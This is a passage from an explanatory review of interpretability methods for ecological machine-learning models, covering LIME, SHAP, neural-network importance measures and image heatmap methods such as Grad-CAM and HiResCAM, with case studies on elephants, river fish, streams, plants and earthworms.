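The time LIME takes to explain a prediction does not depend on the size of the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues explained each prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies. That is quick for three reserves, but at three seconds each, explaining a map with 100,000 cells would take about 83 hours. They also point out that if the black box is highly nonlinear even near the point being explained, no linear explanation may be faithful. Users can detect this by measuring how well the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies, and any LIME explanation should come with that figure.

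### Shapley values, worked by hand

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the score. Shapley values divide the whole score, say 0.80, among the variables. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In a species distribution model, the variables are the players and the score is the payout.

Suppose a habitat suitability model uses rainfall and temperature, and gives one site a score of 0.80. Calculating Shapley values for that site also requires the scores the model would give without knowing one or both variables. Most models cannot run with a variable missing, so the ecologist replaces the unknown variable with values from other places and averages the results, as LMU's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations* describes. Suppose this gives 0.50 with only rainfall known, 0.40 with only temperature known, and 0.30 with neither, which is the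 average score over all places. The Shapley values divide the 0.50 rise from that average to the site's score between the two variables.

Rainfall adds a different amount depending on whether it comes first or second, so the method tries both orders and averages:

| Order | Rainfall adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
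| Average | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Rainfall gets 0.30 and temperature 0.20, which sum to the 0.50 rise. With more variables there are more orders, and the general formula collects them by the set *S* of variables that come before variable *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the set of all the variables, |*S*| is the number of variables in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in *S* come before the variable being explained. For rainfall in the example, *S* is either empty or contains only temperature, and each case has a weight of one half.

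Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a model's score among its variables that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score. A variable that is missing from the input must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before, whatever the other variables are, its contribution must not fall. They named the method SHAP, and most ecologists who use Shapley values use this version.

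The proof does not make the values easy to interpret. In the example, rainfall alone raises the score by 0.20 and temperature alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 0.20 evenly between them. A model with no such interaction, in which rainfall always adds 0.30 and temperature 0.20, gives the same two values. Both models score 0.80 when both variables are favourable, but they differ in ways that matter to a conservationist. If rainfall became average, the first model's score would drop to 0.40 and the second's only to 0.50. Ecologists interested in such combinations have to measure the interaction separately, which some tools can do.

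The values also depend on which places the site is compared with. If the ecologist fills in missing variables from places inside a national park, where the average score is already 0.60, only a rise of 0.20 is left to divide among the variables. The same site in the same model then gets different contributions, because it is being compared with the rest of the park instead of a typical place.

#### What the exact calculation costs

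An exact calculation requires scoring every combination of variables and averaging over many places for each one. Two variables have four combinations, as above, but 19 climate variables have 524,288, and the 52 variables in the plant models of Arens and colleagues have about 4.5 quadrillion. In practice, software therefore estimates the values.

Kernel SHAP, the version of Lundberg and Lee for any model, does this by a weighted regression like LIME's. The two methods differ in their weights, and the site with two variables shows the effect. Suppose LIME gives a weight of 1 to the score with both variables, a half to the scores with only one, and a quarter to the score with neither. The best-fitting line then starts at 0.211 and adds 0.333 for rainfall and 0.233 for temperature. This comes to about 0.78, not the model's 0.80. Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the scores with neither variable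 and with both, which forces the line to start at 0.30 and end at 0.80. The rest of the fit then gives 0.30 for rainfall and 0.20 for temperature, the same as the calculation by hand. For larger tables, the weights for *M* variables are

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where |*z*| is the number of variables present. With 19 variables, a combination containing just one has a weight of 0.05, while a combination of nine has about 0.000002. The program samples the combinations with the largest weights most often, and so needs only a small fraction of the half a million.

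Kernel SHAP normally fills in the missing variables as if they were independent of the known ones, so it can evaluate the model at the same impossible places as partial dependence, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Tree SHAP, a version for random forests and boosted trees, calculates contributions directly from the trees and can also estimate interactions. For a linear regression, the contributions can be calculated without estimation. If trunk diameter in cm is 4 + 1.2 × height in m, and the average tree is 25 m tall, then the height of a 30 m tree contributes 1.2 × 5 = 6 cm.

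Shapley values are local, but an ecologist can average their absolute values for each variable over many sites to get a global ranking. This ranking may differ from one based on permutation importance, because Shapley values measure how much a variable changes the model's predictions rather than how much it improves their accuracy.

### The African elephant, from the continent to a single site

Ryo and colleagues applied several of these methods to one random forest, their elephant model, which shows what global and local explanations add to each other. They used a standard set of climate variables and kept 30% of the data for testing. They wanted to demonstrate the methods rather than learn about elephants, and they did not tune the forest or allow for the similarity of neighbouring records. Ignoring that similarity can make even paintings seem to predict where species live.

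Rainfall in the wettest quarter of the year ranked first in permutation importance. A partial dependence plot showed that suitability rises with this rainfall only up to a certain level. At this scale, the model is consistent with a simple explanation, that elephants need a wet season but do not benefit from an extremely wet one.

The team then used LIME to find the five most influential conditions at each of three randomly chosen sites. All five contributed to the high score at site A. Rainfall in the driest season lowered the score for elephants at site B, and temperature lowered it at site C.

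Rainfall in the wettest quarter, the most important variable for the continent, was not among the top five at any of the three sites. Ryo and colleagues suggest that it explains differences across the whole region, while other variables, such as temperature seasonality, matter more locally. A more specific reason is that the partial dependence curve flattens above a certain rainfall. Where the wet season already brings more rain than that, a slightly wetter or drier season hardly changes the score, so a local method will assign the variable little importance. The forest still uses it to distinguish these places from deserts, so its global importance is high.

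Another possible explanation is that LIME assigned the importance to a different measure of rainfall, since standard climate data contain several that rise and fall together. Ryo and colleagues also warn that the simple local models did not match the forest perfectly, and that showing more than five variables could change the interpretation. They do not report the size of the mismatch, so readers cannot judge how much to trust the reasons given for sites B and C.

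If the local reasons are right, they are more useful to a reserve manager than the global ranking. A manager can sometimes supply water in the dry season, which would be the concern at site B, but can do little about the temperature at site C. Both reasons describe the random forest, though, so a manager would want evidence from the elephants at site B before paying for a waterhole.

### Explaining neural networks before the field had a name

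Ecologists needed to explain black-box models well before LIME and SHAP. By the 1990s they were using neural networks small enough for a researcher to try to explain them directly from their weights. A network with one layer of neurons between its inputs and its output has a weight from each input to each neuron, and another from each neuron to the output. An algorithm G. D. Garson proposed in 1991 combines the sizes of these weights, ignoring their signs, to estimate each input's share of the influence on the output.

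Garson's shares do not show whether an influence is larger than chance would produce. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, added a randomization test. The researcher trains a network and records how strongly each input connects to the output. They then shuffle the output column, such as the number of fish species in each lake, to break its relationship to the inputs, and train the network again. Repeating the shuffling and training many times shows how strong the connections become by chance. The researcher keeps the original connection for an input, such as lake depth, only if it is stronger than nearly all of the random ones.

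The test resembles permutation importance, but it shuffles the outcome instead of an input and trains a new network after each shuffle. This provides a baseline for what chance alone would produce, which basic permutation importance lacks. The test would take a great deal of computation for a modern network with millions of weights.

Researchers soon had several methods but did not agree on which to trust. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven. One of them calculates how much the output changes for a tiny change in an input, the quantity that ALE plots later averaged and added up. Because the comparison used real data, nobody knew the correct ranking. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) therefore used simulated data in which the importance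 of each variable was set in advance. The best method was the connection weight approach, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products with their signs. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, came last.

A likely reason for the gap is that Garson's algorithm ignores the signs of the weights. Suppose an input reaches the output through two neurons, with weight products of +2 and −2. The connection weight approach adds these to get zero, which is correct if the paths cancel out, while Garson's algorithm would count the input as influential. However, the connection weight approach ignores the activation functions, so it can give zero even when the paths do not cancel.

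Comparisons on real data had not revealed that the most popular method was the worst. This is a good argument for testing explanation methods on simulated data, as Yu and colleagues did again 17 years later.

*Methodological issues in building, training, and testing artificial neural networks* (2006) recommended sensitivity analyses, randomisation tests and partial derivatives to make networks more transparent, in part so that other ecologists would accept them. In *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) randomised a network's inputs one at a time to find how much each contributed, a method close to modern permutation importance.

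### Software

Ecologists mostly work in the statistical programming language R, where they can apply all of these methods without writing the algorithms. Ryo and colleagues used the *iml* package, which calculates permutation importance, partial dependence, ICE, ALE and Shapley values for any model, and the *lime* package for local explanations. Their code is public, so a beginner can rerun the elephant analysis. For random forests, the *randomForest* package calculates Gini and permutation importance without another package.

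Apley released the package *ALEPlot* with the ALE method. A newer package, *ale*, adds confidence intervals and statistics for testing hypotheses, according to its manual, *Package {ale}*. *AleCI* also draws confidence intervals, using a resampling method described in *Improving interpretability in machine learning using confidence intervals in ALE plots* (2025). Intervals matter in ecology because many studies have only a few hundred records, so a bump in the curve may come from a handful of places. The connection weight approach is still available as the function *olden* in the package *NeuralNetTools*.

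In Python, the main general-purpose machine-learning library, *scikit-learn*, includes permutation importance, partial dependence and ICE plots. Lundberg and Lee's *shap* provides Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP, and Ribeiro and colleagues published their method as *lime*, which is also the name of the R package.

Volunteers or single research groups write many of these packages, and some fall out of use when their authors move on. The date of a package's latest release is worth checking before starting a long project, and is listed on its page on CRAN, the main archive for R, or PyPI, the equivalent for Python. A program's definition of "importance" is also worth checking. Popular packages for boosted trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, can report split importance, so two studies that both rank variables by "importance" may have measured different things.

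## What have explanations shown about species and their environments?

Ryo and colleagues explained their elephant model to demonstrate the methods. Other ecologists have used the same methods to learn about species, with uneven results. An explanation can suggest a new hypothesis or match what field biologists already knew. It can also describe only the model and be easily mistaken for a finding about nature.

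### Fish in Swiss rivers

A species distribution model may give a stretch of river a low score for a fish because the water is naturally too cold, or because engineers straightened the channel. A conservation agency can fix only the second problem, but the model's score combines both. In *Deconstructing the geography of human impacts on species’ natural distribution*, Waldock, Wegscheider and colleagues (2024) used SHAP to separate the natural and human effects for nine fish species in the Swiss part of the Rhine basin.

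Their data came from surveys of 3,216 sites between 2010 and 2023, in which crews stunned fish with an electric current and recorded the species present. The data include observed absences. The team fitted a random forest for each species and tested it on blocks of land left out of the training. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 depending on the species, so the explanations for the worst-predicted fish come from a model only somewhat better than guessing.

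The researchers then calculated SHAP values for about 15,000 small catchments of roughly 2 km² each. A catchment belonged to a species' "expected distribution" if the contributions of the natural variables, such as discharge, temperature and flow speed, added up to a positive number. They looked separately at the human pressures, which were barriers that cut a river into pieces, modified channels, urban land, and the loss of floodplains and wetlands. Waldock and colleagues call the places where natural conditions raise a species' score but human pressures lower it the species' "shadow distribution". For example, if the average score is 0.40, and at one site the natural variables add 0.25 and the pressures subtract 0.15, the site scores 0.50. That is above average, but the site would score higher without the pressures.

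In a model of the spirlin, a small fish classed as vulnerable, poor connectivity (too many barriers) was the most important human pressure overall. But it lowered the score in only 15% of the spirlin's expected distribution, because the poorly connected rivers were mostly ones that didn't suit the fish anyway. Scarce floodplain lowered the score in 62% of the distribution, urban land in 57% and modified channels in 47%. These local values suggest a new hypothesis, that restoring floodplains and channels would help the spirlin in more places than removing barriers, the first priority implied by the global ranking. Most of the other species showed the same mismatch between global and local importance.

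This pattern does not hold everywhere. On the upper Emme, which has had flood defences and hydropower since the late 1800s, poor connectivity lowered the scores of most species. On the more natural Sense, good habitat raised the scores of several species, while poor connectivity lowered the scores of some. The researchers chose these two rivers because they already knew them, so the comparison checks whether the explanations are plausible but does not test them on unfamiliar rivers.

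The study's headline figure, that on average at least one pressure lowered the score in 88% of a species' expected distribution, is less informative. A SHAP value compares a place with the average, and the values for each variable average out to roughly zero over the surveyed sites, so some places must come out negative. The spirlin model had four pressures. If each were as likely to lower the score as to raise it, independently of the others, 94% of places would have at least one negative value, compared with the 89% the team found. The combined effect of all the pressures is a better measure of harm. It was negative in 14% of the spirlin's expected distribution and in 23% on average across the nine species.

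The team also estimated that the pressures reduce suitability by about a quarter. The estimate compares each place with a hypothetical one where every pressure is close to the most favourable value found anywhere, so nearly every real place shows a loss. Two milder assumptions produced much the same map but smaller losses.

The researchers checked the SHAP results by changing the pressures in the data directly, running the forests again and comparing the scores. The two methods agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.88, which is good evidence that the result is not an artifact of SHAP. However, both methods used the same forests, so their agreement is not evidence about fish.

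The choice of variables also limits the findings. The researchers started with 18 variables and dropped several that were correlated with elevation and river size, including nitrogen, phosphorus, insecticide and livestock. From this correlated group they kept only modified channels and urban land, after removing the part that the natural variables could explain, because these two had biologically realistic relationships with the fish. This is a sensible way to handle correlated variables, but it made the explanation unlikely to contradict biologists about those two pressures, and it means the explanation cannot show where pollution is the main problem. The study therefore mostly confirms that barriers and altered channels harm river fish, which closer studies of single species had already found. It adds a map of where each pressure might matter most.

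### Stream health in the United States

A government survey grades American streams as poor, fair or good according to the insects, worms and other small invertebrates living on the stream bed. *Techniques to improve ecological interpretability of black-box machine learning models* (Welchowski and colleagues, 2021) fitted boosted trees to 1,794 of these grades, using 17 variables that describe the stream and the land around it.

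The model predicted the right grade for 57% of held-out streams. Always answering "poor" would have been right 45% of the time.

Region ranked first in permutation importance, followed by bed stability, which measures how firmly sediment stays in place in fast water. Partial dependence plots showed that the probability of a poor grade rises with the share of land that is paved or built over, and that the probability of a good grade starts to fall when this share is only 1–3%. This confirmed earlier findings that paving damages streams, though the usual estimate of the threshold is slightly higher.

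In the ICE curves, which show each stream separately, a more stable bed lowered the predicted probability of a poor grade in the northern Appalachians but raised it in the southern plains. If real streams behave as the model does, stabilising a stream bed would help in the first region and do harm in the second. However, the researchers found no significant interaction between region and bed stability when they tested every pair of variables, so the contrast is only a lead worth following.

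Interactions accounted for more than half of the variation in the model's predictions. This sounds like a discovery about how complicated streams are, but a comparison with a simpler model suggests otherwise:

| Model | Right on its own training data | Right on held-out streams |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 89% | 57% |
| Logistic regression with a few interactions | 59% | 55% |

The boosted trees had memorised many details of the training streams that did not carry over to new ones, and explanations of the model include those details too. Of the 19 pairs of variables that interacted significantly, 17 affected the grade "fair", which the model correctly predicted in only 18% of the streams that had it. The strongest interaction was between nitrate and sulphate in the rain. It is not among the significant interactions in the logistic regression, so it probably reflects the model and not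 the streams.

The result for bed stability held up better. In the logistic regression, an increase of one unit on its logarithmic scale roughly doubled the odds of a good grade rather than a poor one. Two very different models thus linked higher bed stability to good grades, although they used the same data.

In *Explainable machine learning improves interpretability in the predictive modeling* (2022), Maloney, Buchanan and colleagues used global and local explanations for streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed. They combined the two because managers usually work on one stretch of stream at a time.

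### Why some places have more plant species

Ecologists also model the number of species in a place. Moustakas (2025) used neural networks to study which conditions on Crete are associated with a large number of endemic plants, meaning those found nowhere else. The variables that stood out were the total number of species, the range of elevation and the variability of the climate.

The importance of elevation fits what ecologists already believed. A steep landscape has many climates in a small area, and plants on separate mountains can evolve separately. The total number of species is harder to interpret. If the total includes endemic plants, each endemic species adds to both the total and the endemic count. Both counts will also be higher where botanists have searched more thoroughly. The total can help locate places with many endemics, but it does little to explain why they are there.

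*Associations among soil microbial and plant richness across global terrestrial biomes* has a similar problem. It used SHAP to rank predictors of plant richness around the world, including bacterial and fungal richness, but the bacterial and fungal values at each plant plot came from maps the researchers had produced with models. If those maps rely heavily on climate and soil, a high SHAP value for fungi may partly reflect the effects of climate and soil. Learning whether fungi matter to plants would require soil samples from the plots where botanists counted the plants.

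### One network for 12,738 plants

Newer studies often train one neural network on many species at once, so that what it learns about common species can improve its predictions for rare ones. In *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability*, Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues (2025) trained one on 12,738 plant species, using 95,104 vegetation plots from around the world, and tested it on blocks of land left out of the training data.

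Kernel SHAP fills in missing variables, which can create impossible places. Zbinden and colleagues designed the network, MaskSDM, to be explained without this step. They hid a random selection of the variables at each training step, so the network learned to score a place from whichever variables remained. To check this, they compared MaskSDM with separate networks trained on particular subsets of the variables. It was about as accurate as these, and clearly more accurate than a network with filled-in values.

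The researchers then divided the network's accuracy among its variables. They did this twice, first treating each of six groups of variables as a single player in the Shapley calculation, then treating all 61 variables as separate players. The contributions add up to 42.6 both times, which would fit an average AUC of 92.6 on a scale where guessing gets 50. Adding up the separate values within each group shows how much the two answers differ:

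| Group | As one player | Sum of its separate variables |
|---|---|---|
| Climate (19 variables) | 9.3 | about 24 |
| Location (latitude and longitude) | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Soil (8) | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Notes on the plot, such as its size and tree height (20) | 7.0 | about 4 |
| Terrain (3) | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Human influence (9) | 4.5 | 2.3 |

For the same network and the same plots, climate is either barely more important than location or more than six times as important, depending on whether its 19 variables are counted as one input or as 19. Both results are valid. Because the variables overlap, credit is split among them, but their total is still far larger than the credit climate receives as a single input. A finding that "climate accounts for most of the model's accuracy" may therefore reflect the number of climate layers in the database.

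Latitude and longitude also had the two highest values of all 61 individual variables. Plants don't respond to longitude itself, so the coordinates must stand in for things missing from the data, such as which continents a species ever reached. Paintings could similarly predict where species live without affecting it. The study improves the method for calculating Shapley values, but the ranking describes the network and does not yet provide new knowledge about plants.

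### Earthworms

In *Digging deeper* (2025), Si-moussi, Thuiller and colleagues trained one network on 77 earthworm species and subspecies at 1,346 French sites that the zoologist Marcel Bouché had surveyed in the 1960s. Its true skill statistic averaged above 0.7, and it predicted rare species better than separate models did.

The network was also tested on 1,126 newer finds, from 1998 to 2019. Its recall, the share of these finds in places it had scored as suitable, was 0.4 higher than that of the separate models. The newer data contain no absences, though, so a map that marked all of France as suitable would have perfect recall. Part of the gain could therefore come from the network marking more places as suitable. The finds also cover only 37 of the 77 kinds of earthworm.

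For earthworms, SHAP ranked land cover, rainfall extremes and temperature seasonality highest. Rainfall in the wettest month and in the summer and winter quarters mattered a lot, but total annual rainfall added little. This is plausible, since an earthworm has to survive the driest weeks whatever the yearly total. Si-moussi and colleagues link this result to an earlier experiment in which warming held earthworms back only when it dried out the soil. Some of the other rankings reflect how the data were produced. Soil density ranked above soil texture, but the density values were themselves estimated largely from texture.

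The researchers then grouped the earthworms by their SHAP values, putting together species whose scores respond similarly to the environment. The SHAP values for rainfall produced four groups. One consists mainly of Mediterranean species that do well where rain is very seasonal, probably because they can wait out the dry months dormant in deeper soil. Another contains species that need moisture for most of the year. The values for land cover produced six groups, including specialists of forest, pasture and wetland. No species strongly favoured farmland and a few strongly avoided it, but the training data contain few ploughed fields.

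Much of this agrees with what zoologists already knew, and the authors cite Bouché's 1972 book several times in support. But the network was trained on Bouché's surveys of the same worms at the same sites, so the agreement shows that the method can recover what a good field zoologist noticed, without independently confirming it. The match with a 2019 worldwide earthworm study, which also found that climate matters a great deal, is better evidence. The new hypothesis is that the groups will respond differently as rainfall becomes more variable, and that officials could monitor soils by tracking the groups instead of counting species.

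### Has anyone gone back to the field?

Nobody seems to have counted how often ecologists follow up an explanation with an experiment or new field data. None of the studies above included an experiment to test what its explanation suggested. The earthworm study came closest to using new data, but it tested the network's predictions, not SHAP's explanations of them.

The closest count covers explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that very few papers calling a method explainable test that claim on people. It also cites a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, a third of which supported their explanations only with hand-picked examples. These figures concern whether people can use an explanation. Whether fish do better after a floodplain is restored is a separate question that costs more to answer.

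Testing an explanation on later years takes much less work. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compared explanations from earlier and later years of multi-year field trials. A similarity of 1 means the two explanations point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.83 for the overall effect of the environment but only 0.30 for interactions, in which the effect of the environment depends on the genetic variety. Splitting the data at random instead of by date raised the score for interactions to 0.51, which made them look much more reliable than they were.

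This is a single study of trials, not wild species, but it fits the stream results, where the simple effects of paving and bed stability held up better than the interactions. It also suggests a test that many ecologists could run on their existing data. Lee, Lee and Park (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning approach*, used SHAP on four seasons of mosquito counts from Seoul, partly to suggest variables for the city's mosquito forecasts. They split the data 70 to 30 by trap site and mosquito level. Holding back the last season would have been a more realistic test of forecasting, because some of their variables add up the weather over as many as 60 days and are almost identical from one day to the next.

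Waldock and colleagues list experiments on the pressures as future work. For the spirlin, that could mean restoring floodplains at some sites, removing barriers at others, and surveying fish before and after. The earthworm hypothesis may be easier to test, because ecologists have already resampled Bouché's sites 50 years later. If the groups are real, the species that need steady moisture should have declined most where rainfall has become more seasonal.

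## How is a neural network that reads images explained?

The explanations of fish, stream and earthworm models all use named variables, such as rainfall or the share of paved land. A photograph has only pixels, and shuffling one pixel between pictures, as permutation importance shuffles rainfall, would barely change the network's scores. Most explanations of image networks therefore use regions of the picture. Other methods compare the picture with examples, or search the network's internal signals for something a biologist could name.

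### Feature maps and gradients

Each filter in a convolutional network computes weighted sums across a picture, which form a grid of numbers called a feature map. In a late layer, one map might have high values wherever the picture contains something like a beak. A late layer can have hundreds of maps. Their grids are small, so each cell represents a sizeable block of the picture.

A gradient measures how strongly a score depends on one of these numbers. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 6 for "puma", and raising one cell of one map by 0.01, with every other cell unchanged, would raise the score to 6.03. The gradient at that cell is 3. A gradient of zero means a small change in the cell makes no difference, and a negative gradient means raising the cell lowers the score. Software calculates the gradients for all cells at once by working backwards from the score.

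### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined feature maps and gradients into a heatmap of the regions that raise the score for a chosen class. The method has four steps:

1. Average the gradient over all the cells of each map, which gives one weight per map.
2. Multiply each map by its weight.
3. Add up the weighted maps, cell by cell.
4. Replace any negative total with zero.

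In symbols, where *y* is the class score, *Aᵏ* is map number *k* and *Z* is the number of cells in a map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The last step keeps only the evidence for the class. Cells with negative values often belong to something else in the picture, and without this step the heatmap sometimes spreads beyond the animal. Because the gradients depend on the class, a photograph of a cat and a dog gives different heatmaps for "cat" and "dog".

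An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only on networks that average each feature map to a single number just before the final layer. Rebuilding an ordinary network this way raised its error rate by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM requires no rebuilding and takes one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass.

The heatmap is coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last maps have 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches this grid over the photograph and smooths it, so the soft edges of the heatmap do not show the edges of the animal. A heatmap also shows only where the evidence is, so if it covers a bird's wing, the reader still does not know whether the wing's colour, barring or outline mattered.

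### Where averaging goes wrong

Step 1 can place the heat in the wrong part of the picture. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the maps:

$$L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

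The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. A network with a single map of four cells is enough to show the difference:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

*A* is the feature map and *G* holds the gradients. Their average is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 1 and returns it unchanged. HiResCAM multiplies the cells in pairs:

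$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM's heatmap peaks at the top left, and HiResCAM's at the bottom right. If the network's last step is a weighted sum of the cells, the gradients are the weights, and the score is 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4. Setting the top-left cell to zero leaves the score at 4, while setting the bottom-right cell to zero reduces it to 0, so HiResCAM is right. If the top-left cell covered a bush and the bottom-right cell a bird, Grad-CAM would wrongly suggest that the network had relied on the bush.

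Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is correct in this sense for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, meaning a single weighted sum of all the cells, when it is applied to the last convolutional layer. Neither method has this guarantee for networks that end in several such layers. The two methods give the same result on the last maps of many common designs, including ResNet and DenseNet, which average each map before the final layer. Every cell in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. An ecologist whose species classifier is a standard ResNet can therefore use either method on its last maps.

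To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to remove that averaging from a ResNet and a DenseNet. They then showed 250 pairs of heatmaps from the ResNet to 42 online workers. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For birds, they judged Grad-CAM more focused 61% of the time and HiResCAM 26%, but HiResCAM's heatmaps matched hand-drawn outlines of the birds slightly better.

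Explanations are often judged by how much of the heat falls on the animal. Draelos and Carin reject this measure because if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap will highlight the water and score badly. Once the heatmap method is known to be faithful, the measure can be used to evaluate the network instead. Bent and colleagues recommend measuring the share of heat inside the animal's outline over a whole test set, and comparing it between habitats, seasons and types of error. This can reveal that the network relies on a shortcut, but if the heatmaps aren't guaranteed to be faithful for that network, a low share could also come from an error in the heatmap.

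### Covering up parts of the picture

LIME does not use gradients. It divides a photograph into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out. As with climate variables, it then fits a linear model to the network's predictions, here with one coefficient for each patch. If a heron's body gets 0.5 and the reeds behind it 0.3, the network relies partly on the reeds.

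LIME's result depends on how the software draws the patches. If one patch contains both a white belly and the snow behind it, LIME cannot separate their effects. Object detectors are harder to explain with LIME because they return a box for each animal instead of one score for the whole picture. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a harbour-seal detector in *On Thin Ice* and had to change how it draws patches and how it combines the evidence for several animals.

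A perturbation test is more direct. The ecologist covers one region of the picture, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. Two common summaries are the flip rate (the share of pictures in which the prediction changes or disappears) and the confidence drop (the average fall in the score).

Covering parts of a picture can also test a heatmap. If covering the hottest tenth of the picture lowers the score no more than covering a random tenth, the heatmap has probably missed what the network used. This check, called a deletion test, is model-agnostic.

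Covering one patch of an image at a time can miss features that the network uses. If either a heron's bill or its neck is enough for the network to identify the bird, covering only one leaves the score unchanged, so both would wrongly be judged unimportant. LIME is less prone to this error because some of its altered copies of the image have both patches covered.

The other problem is that a black rectangle in the middle of an animal is unlike anything in the training pictures, so the score may fall because the evidence has gone or because the picture has become strange. On the seal detector, masking the animal suppressed the detection in 97% of tests, but blurring it did so in only 21%. Part of this gap is informative, because blurring leaves much of the animal's shape in place, but an ecologist who tried only masking could reach a very different conclusion from one who tried only blurring.

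### Replacing the animal or its background

A generative model can replace part of an image with something realistic. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) outlined each animal with Segment Anything, a general-purpose program for tracing objects. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace the animal with plausible ice or water. They also pasted the original animal onto a new background.

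Removing the animal from an image tests whether the detection depends on it, and replacing the background tests whether the animal alone is enough. For the seal detector studied by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, removal usually ended the detection and a new background rarely did. Neither edit shows which part of the animal matters, so a detector that responds to any dark, curved shape would pass both tests as easily as one that responds to flippers. They suggest editing single body parts, such as the head, as a next step.

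Generated pictures introduce errors. When the team asked for a boat in place of the seal, the generator produced a convincing one in only 20 of 44 pictures. Some similar-looking replacements gave opposite results, with no detection for one and a detection at a confidence of 0.45 for the other. An outline that is slightly too tight may also leave a trace of the animal. Someone therefore has to check the edited pictures before counting the results.

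Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend the method for validation and for investigating failures rather than for routine use, partly because of the computing time it needs. They cite a speed of 50,000 generated pictures in five days on one graphics processor, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, a few hundred test pictures would take about an hour.

### Comparing with examples and concepts

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, much as a person identifies a bird with a field guide. During training, the network learns several prototypes for each species, each tied to a small region of a training picture. For a new photograph, it measures how closely any region matches each prototype and adds up the similarities to get a score for the species. The explanation is a pair of image regions that the network found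 similar, such as two crests.

The network uses the similarities in its calculation, so the explanation does not have to be guessed separately. However, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that such networks need their own training, so the approach cannot explain an existing network. For an existing network, an ecologist can instead retrieve the training pictures whose internal signals are most similar to those of the new picture. Bent and colleagues suggest this for rare species, where an expert may want to see what a doubtful detection resembles. With both methods, a person still has to interpret the similarity and may misread it. An ornithologist may think two regions match because both show crests, when the network matched them because both have a green tinge.

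Concept methods start from an idea in the biologist's mind. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a researcher using TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) does the following:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes and a random set of other pictures.
2. Record the network's internal signals for all of them.
3. Find the direction in those signals that best separates the striped pictures from the rest.
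4. Check how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra".

Step 4 of TCAV measures how the score responds to a change, so Stevens and colleagues are a little too harsh when they object that TCAV shows a correlation between signals and concepts without proving that the concept drives the decision. The weak point is what the direction represents. If most of the striped pictures were taken in grassland, it may represent grass as much as stripes.

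A concept bottleneck network first predicts named traits, such as fin shape, and then derives the species from those traits alone. A biologist can correct a predicted trait and see whether the predicted species changes. Someone has to define the traits and label them in many pictures, and Bent and colleagues warn that badly specified concepts would only replace one kind of opacity with another.

### Which method for which task?

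Bent and colleagues match 15 methods to three tasks: classifying a whole picture, drawing a box around each animal (detection), and tracing the exact outline of an animal, a tree crown or a reef (segmentation).

| Method | What it does | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, HiResCAM | Heatmap from feature maps | yes | yes | yes |
| EigenGradCAM | Heatmap from feature maps, not tied to one class | yes | yes | – |
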